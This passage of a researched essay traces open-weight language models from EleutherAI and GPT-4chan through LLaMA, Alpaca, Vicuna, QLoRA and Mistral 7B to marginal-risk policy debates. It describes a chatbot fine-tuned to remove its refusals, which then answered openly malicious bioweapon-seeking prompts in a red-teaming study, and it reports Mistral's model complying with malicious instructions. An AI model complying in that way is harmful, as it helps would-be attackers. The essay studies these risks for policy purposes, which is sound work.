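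If the worst actors are states and big criminal organisations, publishing the weights gives them little that they could not already get. But if many small actors together cause serious harm, EleutherAI's assumption about the dangerous 1% is wrong. The group offered no data to support that assumption.

A developer can also let researchers study a model without publishing it, for instance by giving selected groups the weights under contract. EleutherAI answered that companies have an incentive to play down risks and discourage outsiders from probing for them. A company can refuse access to its critics, and a student without connections may never get it. This is a good reason to want access that doesn't depend on companies, though a public body that lent out models could provide it too.

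In a comment under the LessWrong post *How harmful are improvements in AI*, an EleutherAI member wrote that the group's models were so far behind the leading ones that releasing them hardly advanced AI's abilities. But the same gap limits what researchers can learn from these models about the systems that worry them most. EleutherAI's safety argument therefore requires models that are weak enough to publish and still strong enough to be informative. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B plausibly met both conditions in 2022, but later models may not.

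The group accepted that its case had limits. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a model might do. It did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models. Black and colleagues likewise wrote that their argument depended on the circumstances of this one release.

### GPT-4chan

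In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is notorious for racism and antisemitism, and other researchers had already collected more than 130 million of its posts in a public dataset. Kilcher called the new model GPT-4chan. He used it to run bots on the same board without telling the people there, and the bots made over 30,000 posts within days.

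Kilcher then published the weights on Hugging Face. He pointed out that the model beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This result suggests that the test was a poor guide to how a model behaves.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning what Kilcher had done, and several hundred researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but they objected that Kilcher had deployed the bots among people who had not agreed to take part. Kilcher called it a prank and said that nobody had shown any actual harm.

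Hugging Face at first disabled the box that let visitors try the model on its site but left the files available to download. It later blocked downloads as well.

The episode shows how much easier a base model makes it to build such bots. Kilcher did not need the months of work or the Google chips that went into GPT-J, and EleutherAI had no way to withdraw the model from him. The episode is weaker evidence of serious danger, because the bots were adding offensive posts to a board that was already full of them. The same method would have worked on a forum for teenagers with depression, for example, where the posts would have mattered more.

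### The end of volunteering, and Pythia

EleutherAI nearly fell apart after GPT-NeoX-20B. Its second retrospective attributes this to its leaders leaving for paid jobs. Wang and Leo Gao, the lead author of the Pile, went to OpenAI. Leahy, who had found that unpaid people will not do boring work for long, founded a company, Conjecture. The volunteers had been learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year while working for free. In early 2023 the group became a non-profit institute, and The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that 20 researchers could now work there full-time.

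The need for EleutherAI's large models had also shrunk. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely downloadable language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth. Bigger organisations were now publishing large models, so EleutherAI turned to the research it had wanted them for.

Its main tool was Pythia, a set of 16 models that 13 researchers described in 2023. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, provided computing. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The researchers trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens, using the same order for all models trained on the same version of the data. They saved each model 154 times during training, so others can check what data it had been trained on and what it could do at each of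 those points.

This made new kinds of experiment possible. In one, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from a snapshot, after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on a standard test. In another, they found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to how likely a model was to memorise it. They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about frequently mentioned facts only after about 45% of training.

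These studies support EleutherAI's claim that outsiders can do useful research with open models. Weights alone would not have been enough, because each experiment relied on the training data or the saved snapshots, and most open-weight developers publish neither. EleutherAI has since used its control over training data to test whether leaving out dangerous material makes an open model safer.

Pythia has stayed in use far longer than models built for performance. Its 160-million-weight model had about 13.4 million recorded downloads by May 2026, though Lambert and Brand warn in *The ATOM Report* (2026) that bots and automated software tests inflate the counts, especially for small models. Researchers still had reason to use it because it takes little computing power to run and they know exactly what text it was trained on.

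## 2023 and 2024: Cheap student models and Mistral 7B

In 2021, volunteers who wanted a large model with public weights had to train it themselves. In 2023, a leak gave students a better base model than any volunteer group had built. On 24 February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It sent the weights only to researchers, officials and members of civil society whose applications it approved individually, and its licence ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a 4chan user posted a torrent of the weights, which let people download them from one another's computers instead of a central site.

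Most of the well-known models that small teams released over the next few months were derivatives of LLaMA. Their makers reported spending a few hundred dollars on each, and some people concluded that the large companies could no longer keep their lead.

### A leaked base model

Meta used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. That is nearly ten times the compute used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest model, and more than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

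According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that sharing the model with researchers still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta sent GitHub, the code-hosting site, a takedown request about a user who had posted the model, and the user's page went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. None of this affected the torrents. CyberScoop reported that someone had filed a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add a download link.

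The two Brown students had rebuilt GPT-2 without OpenAI's weights, whereas LLaMA spread because somebody passed on a copy. The leak shows how hard it is to keep weights confidential after sharing them with a large group, but it doesn't show that outsiders could have trained the model. As with the groups that had replicated GPT-2, one person could make the model public even if everyone else chose not to.

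Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher who expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and blamed Meta for distributing the model at all. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the same month, took the opposite view, though neither side had measurements of harm. It argued that earlier open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done far more good than harm. It also pointed out that, after the leak, people with bad intentions would use the weights while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's licence.

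Hobbyists soon ran the smallest LLaMA on very cheap machines. They quantized its seven billion weights to four bits each, which shrank the model to 3.5 gigabytes. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records their progress over a few days in mid-March. One person ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer with four gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Another ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later somebody reached one token per second on an older phone.

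### Alpaca for under $600

The leaked models could continue a text but were poor at following instructions. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford published a cheap way to fix that. *Alpaca* (2023) required a strong base model and a large set of instructions with good responses. The group used LLaMA as the base model and got the responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that anyone could query for a fee.

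They started with 175 seed tasks, pairs of instructions and responses that other researchers had written by hand. They gave text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and prompted it to write more. Repeating this produced 52,000 different instructions with responses for less than $500.

Then they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on the 52,000 examples, adjusting its weights to make OpenAI's response to each instruction more likely. This took three hours on eight A100s and would have cost less than $100 from most cloud providers.

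The total of under $600 excludes almost everything that made the model good. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) lists 82,000 GPU-hours for training LLaMA 7B, compared with 24 for the Stanford group's training. At $2 per GPU-hour, training LLaMA 7B would cost $164,000, not counting Meta's research or the other three LLaMA models. The $600 also excludes Stanford salaries and whatever OpenAI had spent developing text-davinci-003.

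The five student authors tested Alpaca by comparing its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. The test instructions also came from the same project as the seed tasks. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small and not very varied, and they showed Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974.

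The group published its data and code but asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. It restricted Alpaca to academic research because of Meta's licence, because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and because the group had not built adequate safety measures. The group reasoned that describing such a simple recipe already told people what they could do, so publishing the data and code added little risk.

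Visitors could try Alpaca on a public web page. The group ran its output through OpenAI's content filter and added a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps others recognise machine-written text. It soon took the page down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", but the published data and code remained available. By then the programmer Eric Wang had released his own version of the recipe, which took hours to run on one gaming graphics card.

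A LessWrong thread also titled *Alpaca* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who thought people had not grasped "what a big deal" the Stanford result was. OpenAI had kept its model's weights private, but a small group had paid for the model's output and used it to obtain some of what made the model useful. It was harder to tell how much they had obtained than the 90 to 89 score suggested.

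### Vicuna and grading by GPT-4

Nine students and three advisers at five universities, who later worked under the name LMSYS, released Vicuna on 30 March 2023. They collected, for free, about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. They removed some of the poor or inappropriate ones and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the rest. Training took a day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300 instead of $1,000, because they rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment.

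The announcement said that Vicuna had reached "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk led to a note calling the test "fun and non-scientific", but others often repeated the number without the note. The students had prepared 80 questions with the help of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers and asked it to mark each out of ten. Vicuna's marks added up to 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

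Such a percentage makes a weak model look strong. When GPT-4 compared untuned LLaMA 13B with Vicuna, it gave LLaMA 513 marks. That would be 74% of ChatGPT's total, even though untuned LLaMA often fails to follow instructions at all. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and coding answers, and that Vicuna did badly at mathematics.

Vicuna received more than 12,000 stars on GitHub within two weeks, according to *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, an announcement from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that people noticed the project, not necessarily that they used it.

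To compare chatbots better, the students then set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. By June 2023 they were ranking models using 42,000 of these votes as well as scores given by GPT-4 (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023).

### Fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model on one GPU

Alpaca and Vicuna used the smaller LLaMA models partly because the largest one needed too much memory. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) reported in *QLoRA* that ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-weight model takes more than 780 gigabytes, or about ten A100s. The hardware must store each weight (two bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (another two), and running averages of its past adjustments (eight). That is twelve bytes per weight, or 780 gigabytes for 65 billion weights.

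The four researchers, all at the University of Washington, brought this below 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU. They combined two ideas.

The first was an existing method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them. A layer of a language model multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W. With an adapter the output becomes

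Y = XW + s·X·L₁·L₂

where s is a fixed scaling number and L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million weights. If L₁ is 8,000 by 16 and L₂ is 16 by 8,000, they hold 256,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. Only these few need the extra ten bytes each.

The frozen weights still take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the second idea was to quantize them to four bits, or half a byte. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Most weights in a trained model are close to zero, so evenly spaced values would leave some of the 16 almost unused. Dettmers and colleagues spaced the values so that about the same number of weights round to each. During training, the program converts a layer's weights back to 16 bits when it needs them for a calculation, and changes only the adapters.

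Two smaller memory savings made the model fit on the GPU. Each block of 64 weights shares a scaling number, and storing these numbers at full precision adds half a bit per weight. Quantizing them as well saved about three gigabytes. The program also moves some of the data used in training into the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU is about to run out.

In *QLoRA*'s tests, the compression had almost no effect on quality. Compressed models of 7 to 65 billion weights, tuned with adapters, averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 53.0% for uncompressed models tuned with adapters. The researchers could not afford to compare the method with full fine-tuning at the two largest sizes.

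*ModuLoRA* (2023) soon went further than QLoRA, describing a two-bit version that handled the 65-billion-weight model in 21.8 gigabytes, few enough to fit on a gaming card, although the test used only short texts. QLoRA remains in use. *What Broke & Why*, a training guide published in November 2026, describes using it to hold a 30-billion-weight Qwen model in about 18 gigabytes.

With QLoRA the Washington group built Guanaco, a family of chatbots based on LLaMA. The largest took 24 hours on a single GPU.

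| Model | Base model | Fine-tuning examples | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 written by text-davinci-003 | 8 A100s, 3 hours |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | 8 A100s, 1 day |
| Guanaco | LLaMA 65B | about 9,000 from volunteers | one 48-gigabyte GPU, 24 hours |

Guanaco's training examples came from Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and rated conversations. The project's rules forbade using GPT models. Yannic Kilcher, who made GPT-4chan, was one of its organisers.

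On the 80 Vicuna questions, GPT-4 gave the largest Guanaco 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The researchers gave several reasons to distrust this figure. GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first, so Guanaco got 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other. It also rated its own answers higher than people did. Human raters placed the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion weights, slightly above the one with 33 billion, which suggests that the 80 questions could not separate the models. On a larger set of 953 questions, ChatGPT did slightly better.

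Fine-tuning had not added much to Guanaco's knowledge either. It scored 62.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 63.4% of the untuned LLaMA 65B. When asked to factorise 1,833, Guanaco first called it prime and then listed the wrong factors. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the available tests were not yet a reliable measure of chatbot quality.

### Whether the large companies had a moat

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo about these models. It later leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified Sernau and explained that the title, "We have no moat", refers to the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage over competitors.

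Sernau argued that outsiders were overtaking Google because they could try ideas cheaply. An adapter cost about $100 and took less than a day to train. People could build each improvement on the last, while a company that trained a giant model from scratch threw away all the earlier ones. He expected this to make up for the small size of the outsiders' models, and thought the best of them were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He argued that nobody would pay Google for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and work with the outsiders, as Meta was doing by accident.

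Google and OpenAI kept their models private partly to control what people did with them. He also argued that "this control is a fiction", because anyone with bad intentions could use a free model instead.

Sernau was right about the price of fine-tuning. But he compared the cost of an adapter with the cost of a base model when he wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion weights what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. Meta had used 135,000 GPU-hours to train LLaMA 13B, which would cost $270,000 at $2 an hour. His argument about stacking improvements also assumed that fine-tuning adds ability, an assumption that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, soon tested.

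Sernau had cited Koala, a LLaMA derivative from Berkeley, as evidence that people could not tell such models from ChatGPT. All seven people who had built Koala then helped write the study that did most to undermine his case, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). It measured what a model gains from training on ChatGPT's answers.

They used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. For general training they combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this material to see whether more helped.

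They first had about 70 paid raters compare answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. The raters judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers wrote that the quality surprised them at first.

Then they ran tests on general knowledge, factual questions and programming, all with known correct answers. The imitation models did no better than the untuned base models, and more imitation data did not help. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. ChatGPT scored 31.

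| Base model | Untuned | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 factual questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, did so 83% of the time. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model was asked to explain a machine-learning method. It produced the same neat layout as ChatGPT, with an introduction, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong, which a rater who did not know the subject could hardly have noticed.

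Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the amount of training. A base model gets its knowledge from about a thousand times as much text as they used for imitation, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present what it already knows. They concluded that the way to improve open models was to build better base models. Guanaco learned from examples written by people, and its exam results also fit this explanation, so the weakness does not seem limited to models that imitate ChatGPT.

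For the last column of the table, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test. Training on these closed seven points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Imitation therefore works much better for a narrow skill than for general ability. This matters for policy because somebody who wants a model for one harmful purpose may not need one that rivals ChatGPT in general ability, and could get further by imitation than the study's title suggests.

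The study has other limits, most of which its authors list. They trained only on finished answers, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap. The largest base model had 13 billion weights, and the researchers expected imitation to be highly effective with a strong base model. Much stronger base models have since become public, which is one reason distillation became a dispute between American and Chinese companies in 2026.

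The study undercuts only part of Sernau's claim about misuse. Companies could not stop someone from using the leaked LLaMA for spam. But they still controlled access to the capabilities that their own models had and LLaMA lacked, and a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning did not give LLaMA those capabilities.

### Mistral trains its own base model

On 27 September 2023 a small team released a better base model, Mistral 7B, which had about seven billion weights. The team was Mistral AI, a company started in Paris that spring by one founder from Google DeepMind and two from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA. It released the model by posting a torrent link on X with no explanation. Mistral reported that the model beat Llama 2 13B in every test the company ran. Meta had released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, in July, and the 13B version was almost twice as large as Mistral 7B. Mistral's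 licence let anyone use and sell its model.

Mistral was a small team by headcount, still with only about two dozen employees at the end of 2023, but it had far more money than the student groups. It had raised €105 million in June, before it had a product, largely because investors trusted founders who had already built such models. The release shows that a few experienced people with a large budget could match a technology giant at this model size, but it is weak evidence of what a university laboratory could have done.

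Mistral also published a version that followed instructions. Mistral wrote in the description that the model had no moderation mechanisms and that the company hoped to work with users to add some. Critics quickly found that the model answered requests that other companies' chatbots refused. Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests chatbot safety, said that it readily complied with malicious instructions. He supported open models, but objected that Mistral had released this one without discussing its safety.

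In Mistral's defence, users could have fine-tuned away any refusals the company trained into the model. They could also have built a chatbot without refusals from Llama 2's base weights, which were public too. The missing moderation therefore gave determined users little they couldn't get otherwise. It mattered more for people who would use the model as downloaded, such as developers who put it into an app without checking its output. Testing the model and reporting the results would also have cost Mistral little compared with training it.

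Other developers adopted the model quickly. Lambert and Brand count the new derivatives that people upload to Hugging Face each month, by base model. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023, when it also released Mixtral, a larger model. The count includes only derivatives of about 1,500 leading models, and only those with more than five downloads. It leaves out copies that people merely converted to run on their own computers.

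Mistral, less than a year old, had thus become the main supplier of base models to other small teams, a position that Meta had gained through a leak. Mistral soon lost that position. Europe's share of new derivatives fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, and Mistral accounts for nearly all the European models in these figures. But its early models stayed popular. By May 2026 people had downloaded the second version of its 7-billion-weight instruction model 58.7 million times, more than either of Meta's original Llama 3 models of similar size. Mistral also used its new standing to argue for lighter rules on open models in the EU's AI law.

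### Llama 3-V

On 29 May 2024 two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, announced Llama 3-V, a model that could answer questions about images as well as text. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* reports their claims that it could be trained for under $500 and performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After Alpaca and Vicuna, such a low price from Stanford was no longer surprising. Llama 3-V reached the top five of Hugging Face's list of trending models, according to *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (Ramos, 2024).

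Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from a laboratory at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a Beijing start-up. A GitHub user posted a long comparison of the two. Yicai's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

The most convincing evidence came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts written on strips of bamboo. The Chinese team had scanned and labelled characters from the slips for training but had never published the data. Llama 3-V could read the characters too. SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes a member of the Tsinghua team as saying that even the mistakes were the same. Two groups working separately would be unlikely to make the same mistakes on data that only one of them had.

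Garg and Sharma apologised on X on 3 June and withdrew the model. They said Aljadery had written the code and they had helped promote it without knowing about the Chinese work. They had asked him for the training code and proof that the model was original, but had received neither. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) describes how Chinese state media then used the affair to disparage American research.

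The exposure took only five days. Outsiders could do it because both teams had published their weights, so anyone could run the two models side by side. If the Stanford team had offered Llama 3-V only through a website, users could still have tested it on the bamboo slips, but they could not have compared the files. Even so, the model reached a large audience before anyone had checked it, including the people who promoted it.

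*A GPT-4V Level Multimodal LLM on Your Phone*, the Chinese project's own page, reports that the original model had topped Hugging Face's trending list by 23 May, six days before the Stanford announcement. That model was also a derivative, built on Llama 3, which Meta had trained and given away. Llama 3-V therefore reflected the work of a Chinese laboratory and company, and of Meta, rather than what two undergraduates could build for $500.

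## From 2023: Marginal risk and exemptions for small developers

The leak of LLaMA drew the US Senate's attention to open weights within about three months. On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how Meta had judged the risk of sharing the model. Over the next three years researchers tried to work out how much more harm people can do with an open model than without one, while lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York decided which developers to regulate.

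### Which small models reached the policy debate

The US Senate letter (2023) named one student model, Alpaca. The senators wrote that it was taken down soon after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. But its data and code stayed available, which would have illustrated their worry about irreversible releases better than the example they gave. They also named Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real people. They did not mention Vicuna or anything by EleutherAI.

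Their main evidence against LLaMA was a comparison with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it. This shows that Meta had built in few protections, which is normal for a base model. It is weak evidence that LLaMA adds to the risk of fraud, because a swindler can write the same note without a model in two minutes.

The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and can keep a few companies from dominating the field, and they asked questions without proposing a ban. Hawley went further the next day, when his office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*. It proposed a licence for anyone working on generative models, in a sentence that did not distinguish OpenAI from five students. Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, called the senators'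 letter "a threat made to open source", according to the R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

In Europe, small developers took part in the dispute directly. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, from June 2023, put duties on the makers of large general-purpose models, including models released under an open-source licence. In July, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organisations argued for lighter treatment of open-source work. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The press linked their position to lobbying by Mistral, which had just released Mistral 7B, and by the German company Aleph Alpha. Cheap models that students built from existing ones seem to have played little part in these talks, and the final Act names no developer.

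Newspapers wrote little about student models either. *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, by Paris, Guo and Moon, analysed 223 articles about openness in AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 in four American newspapers, *Le Monde* and *China Daily*. Only 7% appeared before June 2023, and 35% after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Journalists described Llama as open in 77 articles, DeepSeek in 64 and Mistral in 37. None of the eight models they named most often came from students or volunteers.

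The journalists mentioned a benefit to society in 66% of the articles and a risk in 32%, though the state-run *China Daily* raises the first figure. Almost all the English-language articles used the term "open source". Of 92 definitions of openness, 35 referred to source code and only six to weights. A reader who thinks of openness as published code would struggle to see why senators were worried about the release of weights. Paris and colleagues also found that few of the people quoted went beyond a choice between open and closed. That choice leaves out partial exemptions and thresholds, on which legislators spent much of their effort.

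### The marginal-risk framework

The senators' example would have been stronger if they had compared LLaMA with what a swindler could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which appeared in February 2024, turns that comparison into a method. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, but some came from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which have an interest in open release. Their subject was marginal risk, which in symbols is a subtraction:

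marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

People disagree mostly about which baseline to use when measuring the marginal risk of an open model. The model may add little risk compared with what someone can already do using the internet. It may add more compared with a closed model, but that depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and users bypass those too.

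Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted their six steps from computer security, where engineers describe who might attack a system, and how, before choosing defences. An analyst first names the misuse, the people who would attempt it and their resources. The second and third steps are to establish how much of this harm occurs without open models and which defences already exist, from spam filters to criminal law. The fourth step, which makes sense only after the first three, is to look for evidence that open models make the harm worse. The fifth is to consider how easily people could improve the defences, perhaps with the help of the same models. In the last step, the analyst states their assumptions and uncertainties.

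The group applied the framework to two harms and reached opposite answers, which shows that the framework does not always favour release. For attacks on software, the group judged the added risk from the open models of early 2024 to be low, because attackers had long had programs that search for security holes and defenders use such programs too. It judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but now somebody could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and pass it to others with no skill. Many of these generators run on a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading.

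The group also scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered all six steps. The group stressed that an incomplete study can still be right, but cannot by itself show that open models increase the danger. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, misses harms that nobody has thought of, and excludes scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people.

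### Biological misuse, step by step

One of the six incomplete studies concerned biological weapons, the harm people most often cite as a reason to keep weights private. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in biology. Participants played terrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus and were told to state that aim openly in their prompts.

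They put their questions to two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights: Meta's chat model and a derivative that a developer, Jon Durbin, had fine-tuned to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues estimated that this fine-tuning cost $200, compared with $3 million to $6 million for training the original. They spent another $20 training Durbin's version on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. This fits the Berkeley finding that a little fine-tuning adds little general knowledge.

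Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version tried to answer almost all of them. No participant gathered all the necessary information within one to three hours, though one came very close. All but one found the altered model much more helpful.

The experiment is good evidence that people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, but poor evidence of marginal risk. Every participant had the models and could search the web, so without a second group using the web alone, nobody can tell how much of the participants' progress came from a model. The table gives the scores that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues assigned.

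| Step | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Clearly described the danger: untrained people obtaining a pandemic virus |
| Existing risk | None | No estimate of what such people could do without a language model |
| Existing defences | Partial | Covered immunity and scarce skills, but not controls on buying materials |
| Evidence of marginal risk | None | No comparison with the web or with closed models whose safeguards fail |
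| Ease of defence | None | Proposed liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | None | Did not examine what the argument assumed about future models |

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that people ask chatbots about things they could look up because it is quicker, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. They did not claim that the model knew anything secret. Their argument is plausible, and within months two groups measured whether a model makes planning easier.

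*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment by RAND, an American policy research institute. Teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts then rated how feasible the plans were. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a forum summary, quotes the main finding that, across 12 teams, the average ratings with and without a model were "statistically indistinguishable". The experts judged none of the plans viable. Nobody tested whether the teams could have carried them out.

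OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, according to *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

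These trials supplied the missing comparison with the web, but neither directly compared open models with closed ones. Still, if a strong closed model hardly helps people who already have the internet, a weaker open model probably helps them no more. This inference fails if the closed model's refusals held its users back, since users can remove an open model's refusals.

The trials were also small. With about 25 biologists in each of OpenAI's two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without a correction the researchers applied. Such corrections guard against false alarms. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing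 at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so each test has to meet a stricter standard. This is normal scientific practice, but it makes real effects easier to miss, and with pandemics, missing a real effect could do more harm than a false alarm.

### Whether low risk now means low risk later

Gopal and colleagues conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good. "Future models will," they wrote. According to DailyAI, Mouton warned against assuming from the RAND result that later models would also fail to close the knowledge gap.

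This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats the 2024 trials as permanent reassurance. It is a weaker argument for restricting weights immediately, because a similar argument would apply to almost any improving technology with dangerous uses. It becomes more useful when someone specifies in advance which test result would justify a restriction, then tests each new generation of models. Researchers ran experiments on stronger models in 2025 and 2026.

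Marginal risk can also mislead when analysts assess each release separately. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each release looks minor because the baseline already includes the earlier models, but together they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Judging each release by its marginal risk matters for small teams because most of their models are derivatives. A chatbot that students fine-tune from public weights usually adds little risk beyond that of the original model, so it will nearly always pass such a test. The main exceptions are derivatives with their safeguards removed and those trained for a narrow harmful skill. A team that publishes a new base model, more capable than any already public, would find it harder to show that its release adds little risk.

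### The NTIA's advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, asked for public comments and received 332. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them. The agency had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted officials to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

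The agency defined marginal risk more strictly than Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had. It counted a risk only if open weights increased it more than closed weights, ordinary technology or smaller models did. For decisions about restricting weights, it also required the risk to exceed that from open models already in circulation, which regulators cannot recall. The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model did not justify publishing another.

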